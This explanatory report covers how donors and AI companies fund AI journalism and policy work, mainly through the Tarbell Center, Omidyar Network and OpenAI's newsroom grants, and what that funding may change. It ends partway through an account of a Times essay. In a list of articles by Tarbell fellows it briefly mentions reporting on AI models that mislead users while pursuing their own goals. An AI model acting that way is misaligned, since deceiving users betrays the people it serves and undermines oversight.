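# Philanthropic funding of AI journalism and think tanks, and its effect on public debate

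## How donor money reaches reporters and policy experts

Foundations, wealthy individuals and AI companies pay part of the cost of explaining artificial intelligence to the public and to governments. Some of the money goes to newsrooms, where it covers a reporter's salary or the cost of a series. Some goes to think tanks, the research organizations that write policy papers, brief legislators and provide experts for journalists to quote. Some donors fear a catastrophe from AI, others worry about discrimination, corporate power or lost jobs, and the AI companies have products to sell and rules they want to avoid. People on several sides of the debate accuse their opponents of using money to sway it. It is usually possible to find out who paid whom, but much harder to find out what the payment changed.

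### Why newsrooms and think tanks take outside money

Advertising used to pay for most American reporting, but it no longer does. Nearly three US newspapers closed each week over the past year, according to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), and 238 counties now have no locally based source of news. Nonprofit newsrooms have filled some of the gap, and they depend largely on donations. Among members of the Institute for Nonprofit News, a trade association, foundations supplied 48 percent of revenue in 2025, individual donors 33 percent, and advertising, subscriptions, events and other earned income 17 percent, according to Holcomb's *Revenue & Expenses* (2026). Azimi's *Behind the INN Index* (2026) estimates that the association's members make up roughly 77 percent of the known field. A Wyncote Foundation study puts earned income higher, at a quarter to a third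 of funding, but still concludes that philanthropists will probably have to support these outlets for a long time, according to Local News Initiative's *Searching for sustainability* (2026).

Most donor money for journalism has nothing to do with AI. The largest recent effort, a coalition of 144 funders, has put nearly $600 million into local news since 2023, according to *Changing How America Funds Local News* (Press Forward, 2026). Far less goes to AI coverage, but it all goes to one beat, where a few salaries can make a visible difference. Commercial outlets take this money too. Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have all hosted AI reporters paid by a nonprofit, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). The arrangement has obvious appeal for editors with shrinking budgets.

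Think tanks give their research away, so they rely on foundations, companies, governments or individual donors to pay for it.

### The main funders

- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives away mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and is a leading funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, with roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimates to decide where giving does most good.
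- Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped found Skype, gives to many of the same causes.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, both campaigns on the subject and makes grants to others.
- Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar, pays for work on the power of technology companies.
- The MacArthur Foundation is a longtime supporter of the press, with a further set of grants in December 2026 that it announced in MacArthur Foundation's *More than $18 Million to Advance Global Journalism and Defend Press Freedom* (2026), and it belongs to Humanity AI, a group of foundations that wants the public to have more say over the technology.
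- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google has given, by the count of Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*.

### The forms the money takes

General support is money that the recipient may spend on anything, from rent to court reporting. A restricted grant pays only for a named subject or project. Editors prefer general support because restricted grants can raise doubts about the donor's influence on coverage. In 2013, the US public broadcaster PBS launched "Pension Peril", a two-year series on the finances of public employees' retirement plans. It didn't tell viewers that $3.5 million for the series came from the foundation of John Arnold, a billionaire who had been involved in efforts to change pension policy. The New York station behind the series said the foundation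 had never tried to direct the reporting, but returned the money, according to CJR's *For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential*.

A reporting grant is a restricted grant that funds journalism, such as one investigation, a series, or sometimes a whole team. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving largely funds, plans to give out at least $10 million in reporting grants by the end of 2027. Newsrooms may spend the money on new reporting teams and media ventures, among other things (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grants went to two projects at the US radio network NPR, with $480,000 for a video podcast on AI and $250,000 for the other project (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

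In a placement, an outside organization pays a person to work in a newsroom, government office or think tank under the host's direction. Tani found that Tarbell's fellows at The Verge are treated much like junior employees and answer to the site's own editors. Tarbell has a rule, which it calls a firewall, that funders have no say in what the newsroom publishes. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs placements in Washington, where its fellows have worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators.

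Tarbell and Horizon are also intermediaries, which take money from donors and pass it on as grants, fellowships or salaries. So are the Pulitzer Center, which supports reporting, and the Lenfest Institute and the American Journalism Project, through which OpenAI has sent much of its newsroom money. Some donors want an intermediary between themselves and reporters. Tracy Baim, who runs Press Forward's Chicago chapter, told the Associated Press that some foundations had stayed out of journalism partly because they feared being accused of influencing coverage; a pooled fund let them give without choosing an outlet (Gamboa 2026, *Press Forward completes nearly $600M in journalism investments about 2 years early*). But readers may see the intermediary's name and never learn the donor's. Intermediaries can also make donors look more numerous than they are. Tarbell has had eleven funders since 2022,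 but Coefficient Giving provided 89 percent of the $26 million recorded in *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in Manifund's public database of AI safety grants.

### Gifts and other payments

Unlike a donor, an advertiser buys space and controls what goes into it. Newsrooms have had a century to learn how to keep advertising staff away from reporters, but in a small nonprofit the editor may also be the person who deals with donors. Lobbyists try to persuade officials about particular laws. US tax law largely bars private foundations from funding lobbying, though they may fund research that lobbyists later use. In a content licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher for the right to use its articles, which makes the payment a sale rather than a grant. A donor can only decline to renew a grant, so it has less power than an owner, who can dismiss the editor, but that power still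 matters when grants supply half the budget.

Gifts from companies don't fit neatly into these divisions. Tofel once ran the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica and has consulted for two of the intermediaries that distribute OpenAI's money. He thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards its giving as marketing and public relations, meant to help spread its products and perhaps soften demands for regulation. He calculates that OpenAI spent about as much trying to sway one congressional primary in Manhattan as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years. He worries much less about individuals who grew rich from AI, because there will be many of them and they will want different things.

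### Agenda-setting and framing

Researchers on the press separate two kinds of influence. Agenda-setting is influence over which subjects people think are important, as distinct from what they think about them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gave the idea its name in a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, then compared the answers with the previous month's news. The two rankings closely matched. More than 300 studies followed, and most comparisons give a correlation of +0.50 or better between the press's ranking of issues and the public's, according to McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*. (A correlation of +1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation.)

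A correlation alone cannot establish whether the press led the public, because editors also follow their readers, but panel studies and laboratory experiments also suggest that coverage influences which issues people consider important. The effect varies considerably between people. For newspapers, McCombs gives a correlation of +0.29 among people who feel little need for guidance on public affairs, and +0.68 among those who find the news relevant and are unsure what to make of it. Many people are in the second group when it comes to AI. The effect also has limits. The enormous coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky failed to persuade most Americans that it mattered to his performance in office.

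Framing means presenting a subject so that some causes, victims or remedies stand out. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, writes that a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Wording alone can have a large effect. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Entman retells, people chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one program would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but 22 percent did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

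Four framings of AI recur among the donors and recipients. Suppose that a large bank hands most of its software maintenance to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Four competent reporters could write it up like this:

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A system that nobody fully controls can now alter software that moves people's money | Companies racing to release agents before they understand them | Reckless | Safety tests before release, with power to stop it |
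| Ethics and accountability | Customers cannot see or contest the agent's errors, and the bank now depends on one supplier | Secrecy and concentrated corporate power | Unfair | Outside audits, legal liability, competition law |
| Labor | Several hundred engineers may lose their jobs, and juniors their way into the trade | Managers cutting the wage bill | Unjust to the staff | Bargaining rights, notice, retraining |
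| Opportunity | Old software makes banking slow and costly, and rules may delay the cure | Outdated systems and cautious regulators | Wasteful | Light rules and faster adoption |

Every cell in the table could be accurate. The reporters differ in what they lead with and what they leave out, and real articles often mix two or three of these framings.

News outlets also cover AI differently when no donor is involved. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms reported in 31,252 freely readable articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, right-leaning outlets most often reported misuse by malicious people, while left-leaning outlets most often reported social, economic and environmental harm. So if a donor-funded reporter writes about AI differently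 from a reporter at a rival paper, the money is only one possible reason.

### How money could shape debate without instructions

Donors can influence coverage without dictating any of it, most plainly by paying for staff. A newsroom with a grant for AI coverage has an AI reporter, who will find AI stories, while a housing beat that attracted no donor stays empty. In a 2023 survey that CJR cites, nearly a third of 129 foundations had paid for journalism investigating a specific topic. Jessica Huseman, editorial director of the election news site Votebeat, told CJR that newsrooms can take on outside projects they would never otherwise have done until they lose sight of why they exist.

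An intermediary that recruits fellows shapes the list of candidates from which editors and senators hire. It can do this in good faith by looking for people who already think AI is worth building a career around, but such people are more likely than the average young reporter to hold views about AI.

Reporters on deadline also need experts who are available quickly. A think tank with ten salaried AI analysts can provide one within the hour, while an academic with a full teaching load often can't respond that fast. Funding can also keep experts from commenting. A leading authority on ethics in nonprofit media declined to discuss the Tarbell fellowships with Tani because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

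The wish for another grant may also influence recipients. Hansen Shapiro (2026), in *Rebuilding Local Journalism at Scale*, read 559 applications to a Press Forward call for "infrastructure" projects and found that applicants stretched the word to cover ordinary staffing needs. Equity appeared in the applications both as a real problem and as a "framing lens shaped by funder priorities". (Arnold Ventures, the successor to the foundation behind the PBS pension grant, paid for the study.) This is good evidence about how people write applications, but weaker evidence about how they report afterwards, where the worry is about stories that nobody pitches. Tofel trusts editors to keep their independence but warns that bigger gifts bring a bigger temptation to avoid offending the donor. Ben Werdmuller, formerly ProPublica's senior director of technology, hired two AI fellows through a Lenfest program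 that OpenAI helps fund. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) recalls no pressure to relax the newsroom's caution about AI, but ProPublica is large and well known, and a four-person newsroom would have more to lose.

Careers are the slowest route. A fellow who spends a year on AI policy in a Senate office may later write bills, run a think tank program or edit a technology section, and will bring the ideas and contacts from that year. People also go to work for the funders. Coefficient Giving's director of communications, Naina Bajekal, was previously executive editor of Time, one of the magazines that hosted Tarbell fellows.

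### Three different claims

People arguing about this money tend to conflate three claims: that a donor paid for a piece of work, that the work differs from what would otherwise have appeared, and that the difference changed minds or policy.

Grant databases, tax filings and contracts can show whether a donor paid, but not whether the money changed the work. In 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a report on the company's legal threats against nonprofit critics. Tani notes that the company objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the reporting. The PBS refund removed an appearance of influence, which PBS's rules required it to avoid, but did not show whether the series would have been different with another funder.

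To show that a grant changed the work, a researcher must estimate what would have appeared without it. This is difficult because donors pick recipients who already share their interests, and a newsroom that applies for money to cover AI risk may have planned to cover it anyway. A useful study would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost, or a fellow's articles with those of colleagues on the same desk. Readers who do not know who paid for the work would score it.

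Claims that coverage changes people's minds need evidence from audiences, ideally from experiments. Two large experiments give rather different impressions. In one of them, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small outlets to publish articles on approved subjects at randomly chosen times. National Twitter discussion of each broad policy area rose by 13,166 posts over the week, or about 63 percent of a normal day's volume. If small outlets acting together can do that, a modest grant program could plausibly increase public discussion of AI.

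*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) looked at opinions instead. The researchers ran four experiments with Focus Online, a very large German news site, each with more than 3,000 people. They compared the effects of true and fabricated stories on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The stories had large effects on readers' factual beliefs but approximately none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. Neither study dealt with AI or measured the effects of years of steady coverage, but together they make it more plausible that donors could buy attention than agreement.

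A donor might change a law without changing public opinion, since one adviser who persuades one senator would be enough. Opinion polls would not show this influence. The evidence would have to come from successive drafts of the bill, emails, calendars, and officials willing to say whose advice they took and what they had intended to do before they heard it.

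## The Tarbell Center: AI reporters paid by donors worried about AI risk

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI in newsrooms it does not own or edit. Nearly all its money comes from donors who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and its critics think those donors are buying alarmist coverage. This charge is easier to examine than most like it because Tarbell advertised its jobs and appealed to donors publicly, and because an AI company complained about a story by one of its fellows.

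Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022, after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit incubator. The fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical investigation published by the conservative Washington Examiner in late 2025.

### How a fellow reaches a newsroom

The fellowship lasts a year, and the application process takes about six months. For the class that starts in June 2027, Tarbell accepted applications from September 28 to November 22, 2026, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Candidates take a work test in December or January, then interview with Tarbell and later with newsrooms. Selection ends in late March. In the previous round, the form took less than an hour and asked for one to three writing samples. The test took two to three hours, and candidates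 spoke to one to three possible hosts, according to Opportunities for Africans, a listings site.

The host therefore has a say in which fellow it gets, but meets only candidates Tarbell has already let through. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, Tarbell's operations director, Sawyer Bernath (2025), mentions more than 2,000 applications. Tarbell planned to take 20 fellows in 2026, so roughly one applicant in a hundred could get a place.

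Fellows then take a full-time remote course on how AI works and how to report, with guest lectures and graded assignments. In 2027 it runs for nine weeks, followed by a week of in-person talks and workshops in August. The course gives Tarbell its most direct chance to influence how fellows understand AI, because it is the only stage where Tarbell's own staff set the work.

The newsroom placement runs from September to May, and a host and fellow may extend it by a year. Past hosts include Time, CBS News, MIT Technology Review and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Tarbell pays the fellows throughout. Their pay has risen fast, from up to $50,000 for those who started in 2025 to between $75,000 and $120,000 for the class of 2027, depending on experience and the cost of living. Senior fellows in that class, who need at least seven years' experience, receive $115,000 to $135,000. These salaries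 are competitive for a reporter and should attract applicants who could find work in journalism without Tarbell.

The host's editors direct the fellow during the placement. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, confirmed this to Tani, though none would discuss it on the record. Fellows' stories also go through the host's usual fact-checking, as the Washington Examiner acknowledges. Abu-Fadel reports that Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms.

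### Grants, residencies and Transformer

Tarbell also pays for single pieces of reporting. These grants run from $1,000 to $20,000, and freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world may apply, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). The money can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's time.

Published accounts disagree on how much Tarbell gave away before 2026. Abu-Fadel puts the total at about $400,000 over four years. In a 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center said its grants program was already giving out about that much each year and that it hoped to double the program. Neither figure can include payments to fellows, since 16 fellows at up to $50,000 each could cost $800,000 in a single year.

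Residencies go to senior writers, who get time and money to study AI in depth. Three writers had held residencies by September 2025. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at The New York Times, spent six months on research and then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Yi-Ling Liu, previously China editor at Rest of World, covered AI in China. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, turned his residency into a permanent job editing Transformer.

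Transformer is Tarbell's own publication. It had more than 6,000 subscribers in September 2025 and was aiming for more than 40,000, with a staff of five. Outlets including The New York Times, Politico and the Financial Times have cited it. Its intended readers are "key decision-makers" in government and industry, and a newsletter read by a few thousand such people could affect policy even if the general public never heard of it.

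Transformer, a newsletter that Tarbell publishes itself, needs to be judged separately from the fellowship. Crosson's assurance that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" concerns fellows and their host newsrooms, where an editor with no stake in Tarbell decides what to print. Transformer has no such outside editor. It may have complete freedom in practice, but unlike a fellow's article in Time, it depends on Tarbell's restraint.

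Tarbell's newest and largest program is its October 2026 pledge to give $10 million by the end of 2027. The first two recipients are both at NPR. One grant gives $480,000 to "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who used to host the Times podcast "Hard Fork". The other gives the Power and Influence team $250,000 to cover how AI intersects with politics and money. Most future grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though Tarbell may give several million dollars to selected projects. Newsrooms can apply until December 11, 2026. Roush reports that recipients keep control of all editorial decisions.

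Roose told Semafor that Newton had already worked with Tarbell through Platformer, Newton's newsletter, and that Tarbell had not interfered. Roose is in a position to know, but he is also a recipient of the largest grant announced so far.

A pledge this large can make newsrooms dependent on Tarbell. A newsroom that builds a whole investigative team on a $500,000 grant has to find the money again when the grant runs out, and Tarbell will be the obvious place to ask. An editor who dislikes a fellowship can end it more easily, because a fellow is only one junior reporter among many on a desk.

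### Who pays for Tarbell

Manifund's database lists 17 grants to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026:

| Funder | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker | 1 | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | Under 1% |
| Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman | 1 | $10,543 | Under 1% |
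| Six donors through Manifund's fundraising site | 6 | $28,650 | Under 1% |
| **Total** | **17** | **$25,993,457** | |

In September 2026, Tarbell returned the $28,650 from the six small donors to protest Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. The database still counts these gifts.

The database also leaves some donors out. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory names several more, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and the Casey & Family Foundation, but doesn't give amounts, so the total is approximate. Unless the missing donations are very large, one foundation still supplies most of Tarbell's money.

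Figures for Coefficient Giving's support vary widely. Press reports have put it at about $4.7 million, roughly a fifth of what Manifund records. One reason is that the foundation revises its grants after announcing them, so the reported amount can depend on when someone looked it up. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, listed $575,000 for Training for Good, another organization that Crosson co-founded, to fund the Tarbell fellowship, an extension for one fellow and Training for Good's own running costs. A later version, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, dates the grant to September 2023 and gives the amount as $999,000, changed in February 2025.

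That revision explains only a small part of the gap of about $18.4 million. One or more very large recent grants most likely explain the rest. In September 2025 Tarbell was still asking donors for $6.4 million to expand in 2026, and it planned to test newsroom grants with a $500,000 pilot. A year later it could promise $10 million for newsroom grants. None of the other donors in the database gave close to that much.

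The foundation filed the 2023 grant under efforts to build the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risks, not under journalism or press freedom. A foundation that values good reporting for its own sake might still describe a grant in the terms its internal categories allow. But by its own account, the foundation paid for the first fellows as part of its work on catastrophic risks.

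Tarbell discloses every donor who gives more than $10,000. Some of its money is general support that it may spend as it likes, including $807,000 from Tallinn in September 2026. These are good terms by the standards of nonprofit journalism, but Tarbell still depends on a single donor. A firewall can stop that donor from giving orders, but Tarbell would still need to replace the money if the donor left. Marcus Abramovitch, a small donor, discouraged Tarbell from working hard to find money outside Open Philanthropy because he thought groups in the effective altruism movement would end up competing for the same donors.

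### What Tarbell told donors and applicants

Tarbell wrote two fundraising appeals in 2025, each with an offer to match up to $200,000 in gifts. On its page on Every.org, a general donation site, Tarbell promised journalism that "holds power accountable". It mentioned medical breakthroughs and faster growth first, then fake nude images, biased algorithms and scams, and only then pandemics and human extinction, on which it acknowledged "much debate".

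On Manifund, where many readers already worry about AI, Tarbell made a narrower case. It said newsrooms would fail to cover AI with enough urgency, partly for lack of money and partly because of skepticism among journalists that AI could transform society within 20 years or threaten it on a large scale. Tarbell attributed much of that skepticism to ignorance, since few journalists had studied the evidence in depth. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team that understood such risks deeply, and AI to be treated at least as urgently as climate change. It hoped to have supported 10,000 stories by 2030.

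The Manifund appeal implies that better-informed reporting would reduce skepticism about severe AI risk. This doesn't contradict the other text, and all fundraisers adjust their pitch to the audience. In the terms of the previous section, Tarbell openly wants to set the agenda, and it expects well-trained reporters to adopt something close to a risk framing on their own. Whether that counts as ideology depends largely on whether the risks are real. Teaching reporters climate science would also make them more worried, and most editors would regard what they had learned as expertise.

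The job notices show a similar emphasis, though it changed from one year to the next. In the notice for the 2025 class, Tarbell wrote that ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It added that people who want to reduce those risks had neglected journalism as a career, and that reporters could draw attention to particular policy proposals and safety standards. For the following year, Tarbell asked instead for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". It kept the line about policy proposals but removed the mention of safety standards and the remark about a neglected career.

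The new wording is more open, since an optimist can think deeply about AI too. Tarbell made the change before Tani's December 2025 report on the fellowship, so that article cannot have prompted it. The selection criteria, however, may not have changed with the wording. Tarbell posted both versions on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are more likely than most young journalists to worry about AI. The fellowship was also listed elsewhere, including on Opportunities for Africans, and by late 2025 Tarbell stated on its website that it judged applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Checking that claim would require seeing how Tarbell scored the applicants it rejected.

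The subjects that Tarbell pays for have broadened more visibly. The 2025 list comes from Roush (2025), in *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting*:

| Round | Size of grant | Subjects Tarbell sought |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $1,000 to $15,000 | Leading AI companies and potential harms; policymaking; AI in government and the military; capabilities and safeguards; trends that might reshape society "(or not)" |
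| June 2026 | $1,000 to $20,000 | Frontier AI companies; policy and politics; explainers and analysis; government and militaries; effects on labor; China |
| October 2026 | Mostly $50,000 to $500,000 | Frontier AI companies; lobbying and campaign finance; policy in the US, UK and EU; incidents; explainers and analysis; AI's "transformative potential"; China; labor markets |

Labor became a separate topic on the list in 2026, and company conduct appears in every round. A reporter who covers AI as a labor or accountability story could now apply without pretending to care about extinction. "Transformative potential" may invite stories about AI's benefits, but people in this field also use "transformative" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether good or bad. A reporter who thinks regulation is the main danger would find less on the list, though stories on lobbying and policy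 leave some room.

Bernath, who stresses that he was writing for himself, gives two reasons for this breadth. The first is that Tarbell must have made mistakes in its own thinking and would never discover them if it backed only reporters who share its views. The second is that if Tarbell put reporters convinced of extinction risk into every outlet, people would grow suspicious and accuse it of manipulating journalism to spread its own unusual views. This second reason gives Tarbell a lasting interest in supporting people it disagrees with, whatever its private motives. A critic could read it as an admission that the variety is for show, though a sensible manager of any donor-funded newsroom program would say the same thing.

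### The NBC News story about OpenAI

In the autumn of 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that had criticized it. One of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, had helped fund Tarbell, which paid the reporter, but the original version of the story did not disclose this.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC News, which then quietly added a note about the connection to the article. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the fellowship and the complaint.

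Crosson replied in a statement that fellows and hosts have complete autonomy. He said it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings, and that journalists should investigate powerful AI companies. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving, said the foundation plays no part in coverage decisions. She described its outlook as a common-sense view that AI could greatly help science and the economy but also pose unprecedented risks. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

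These replies address interference, but OpenAI's complaint was really about disclosure, and it was right about that. A reader deciding how much weight to give a story about how the Future of Life Institute was treated would want to know that the institute had given money to the organization paying the reporter. NBC accepted this when it added the note. The institute's $150,000 is only about half of one percent of the money in the ledger, and nobody has produced evidence that it bought anything, but disclosure still matters because a conflict of interest doesn't require a bribe.

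OpenAI's complaint did not address whether the threats happened as NBC described them, and that does not depend on who paid the fellow. An outlet with no Tarbell money could have run the same article, and OpenAI would have had less to criticize.

The episode exposes a weakness in Crosson's second firewall, which keeps Tarbell out of newsroom decisions, including whether to tell readers about Tarbell. By October 2026 Tarbell was asking partner newsrooms to disclose its support, but each newsroom could still choose to do so on the article, on a page that few people visit, or not at all.

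### The charge of free labor with a viewpoint

Tani reports a broader objection from people who want faster AI development with fewer rules. They say newsrooms are in effect accepting free labor and letting it tilt their coverage. Tarbell pays the fellows well, but the host newsroom gets a full-time reporter for nine months without paying the salary, which is a substantial gift at the 2027 rates.

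The Washington Examiner cites NBC News, which announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. The timing looks bad, but it does not show that the fellow took anyone's job, because NBC might have cut the same positions without the fellow and had one fewer AI reporter. Still, when a newsroom has to shrink, a beat funded by outside donors is the cheapest to keep.

Tarbell's own figures offer some evidence on whether hosts value the reporters or only their low cost. Tarbell reported in September 2025 that 42 percent of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others freelanced, stayed at their hosts for another year on Tarbell's money, or left journalism. Editors evidently thought a good share of these reporters worth hiring at their own expense. The figure also means that Tarbell's selection and training have effects long after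 the grant ends, which could be seen as the program's success or as the influence its critics object to.

Semafor, where Tani works, took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani discloses this in his article but doesn't explain why, so the episode confirms that a host can end an agreement but isn't evidence for Tarbell or its critics.

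Tani credits the fellows with interesting work and real scoops. But he thinks editors should hesitate to bring in reporters paid by an organization with an ideological position on one of the world's biggest stories while trust in the media is at a record low. He also notes that news companies have loosened many such boundaries, for instance by taking a cut of sales from products they recommend to readers.

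### Do the stories carry the donors' views?

The more serious version of the charge of purchased ideology is that Tarbell picks and trains people who will write stories expressing worry about AI without being asked. Their published work is the best place to look for signs of this. The charge could also mean that donors tell fellows what to write, but nobody has offered evidence of that, and such a scheme would have to get past editors at a dozen or more competing outlets.

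The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. It cited articles on deepfakes, cheating, bigoted output, threats to sensitive data, data centers' energy use, chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, and models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals.

Only the last of these clearly belongs to the catastrophic-risk agenda. Self-harm, bias and energy use are standard topics in coverage of AI ethics and accountability, and reporters with no connection to Tarbell regularly write about them. An article on cheating would do little to spread fear of human extinction. The review also does not count similar stories by colleagues on the same desks for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether the "most frequent" topics reflect Tarbell's influence or the ordinary news about AI in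 2025.

The Examiner concedes that some fellows wrote about useful applications of AI. The fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese company had used AI to make its research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study on the possible mental health harms of chatbots that flatter their users. The Examiner treats the second article as a sign of slant, but a technology reporter who came across both stories in one week would normally write both. The Examiner also notes that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every newsroom a reason to run gloomy AI stories, with or without donor funding.

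Its wider argument about funders is weaker still. The Argument, a center-left outlet, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. It later ran a headline supporting the right to sue AI companies and a favorable review of a book about AI and human extinction. But Open Philanthropy had paid for coverage of a different subject, and opinion writers at a center-left magazine might easily have held these views without the grant.

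Tarbell lists 12 stories that it is proud to have supported. The list is useful evidence of what it funds, although Tarbell chose the stories itself. Judging by their titles, three deal with safety testing or an engineered pandemic. Four concern the conduct of companies or their dealings with government, including one on attorneys general who reprimanded OpenAI over child safety. The rest cover energy, security problems with AI agents, gambling bots, benchmarks and a scientist who left the United States for China. No title leads with something good that AI has done. The list gives little support to the claim that Tarbell buys stories about extinction, and more to the claim that it buys critical ones.

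Critics have also suggested that the money serves Anthropic. Tani describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to the company, a rival of OpenAI that takes a more cautious public line on AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026), published by the Examiner in September 2026, took up the same theme. If Tarbell existed to help Anthropic, its fellows would be expected to avoid criticizing the company. Tani found that some of their work had criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some had been positive about AI. This rules out a strict ban on criticizing Anthropic, but he does not name the articles or say how many there were, so fellows may still tend to focus their criticism elsewhere.

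People the fellows interview offer another kind of evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the safety lab Apollo Research, wrote that Tarbell's reporters often ask better questions than their senior colleagues and make far fewer factual errors. He added that he did not mean they shared his opinions, and that many of their questions were critical. Hobbhahn recommended a $10,000 donation because of the quality of their work, and his lab works on the risks that worry Tarbell's donors, so he is not neutral. But accuracy is easier to judge than balance, and an expert is well placed to tell whether a reporter has read the relevant research.

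Some donors hoped to persuade the public. Nick Saraev, who gave $1,000 and had no say over any newsroom, commented on the Manifund appeal that raising ordinary people's understanding of AI safety was a crucial lever, and that much of the public still took ideas such as an AI takeover for science fiction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of the donors' fears, called for better journalism in a November 2025 review that Manifund reproduces, and said he would be fine with giving Tarbell more money. But he doubted that the field needed further investment, or that people who wanted to report on AI needed a fellowship to do it, because there was more technology reporting every day.

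## Omidyar Network's reporters and donors who own shares in AI companies

Omidyar Network pays freelance reporters directly and lets them sell their stories wherever they can, whereas Tarbell places its reporters in newsrooms. Omidyar also owns shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Without those shares, the program might have attracted little notice. In November 2026 The New York Times published an essay about Anthropic's employees by a former resident of the program, and critics asked why the Times had not told readers about the shares.

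### The residencies

Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* lists 33 reporters in the program, which began in 2023. The job listing for the winter 2026 class, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered residents $8,000 a month for six months plus $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in all. In return, residents publish about one piece a month, attend at least one gathering and talk to Omidyar's staff about twice a month. Omidyar promises to have "no editorial discretion" over their work.

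The classes have grown quickly. Omidyar Network named three reporters in December 2024 (Omidyar Network, 2024) and six the following July (Omidyar Network, 2025). The listing for 2026 offered up to five places, but Omidyar announced nine residents (Omidyar Network, 2026). It has also started a separate fund for single projects, with grants starting at $5,000 (Omidyar Network, 2025).

Applicants describe their proposed stories in as much detail as they can, and Omidyar favors certain subjects, including market concentration, worker power, open-source AI and the rules that govern technology. The 2026 residents planned to cover the hidden gig work behind AI, chatbots in schools, the Pentagon's dealings with Silicon Valley, and technology companies' attempts to influence policy. Past residents include the labor journalists Kim Kelly and Hamilton Nolan. The stories are mostly about ethics, accountability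 or labor, and hardly any are about catastrophe. Omidyar can strongly influence what gets covered while keeping its promise about editing, because it chooses among story plans before it pays anyone.

Freelance work also creates a disclosure problem that Tarbell's placements mostly avoid. A newsroom that hosts a Tarbell fellow knows who pays the salary, but an editor who buys a story from an Omidyar resident may not know about the stipend unless the writer mentions it.

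### The essay in The New York Times

On January 15, 2026, Omidyar announced nine residents, including Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter about AI and Silicon Valley. Sun was to cover the AI industry's communities, values and subcultures during the residency, which was due to run until mid-July. In April, the Times published a guest essay by Sun about Silicon Valley's fear of a permanent underclass.

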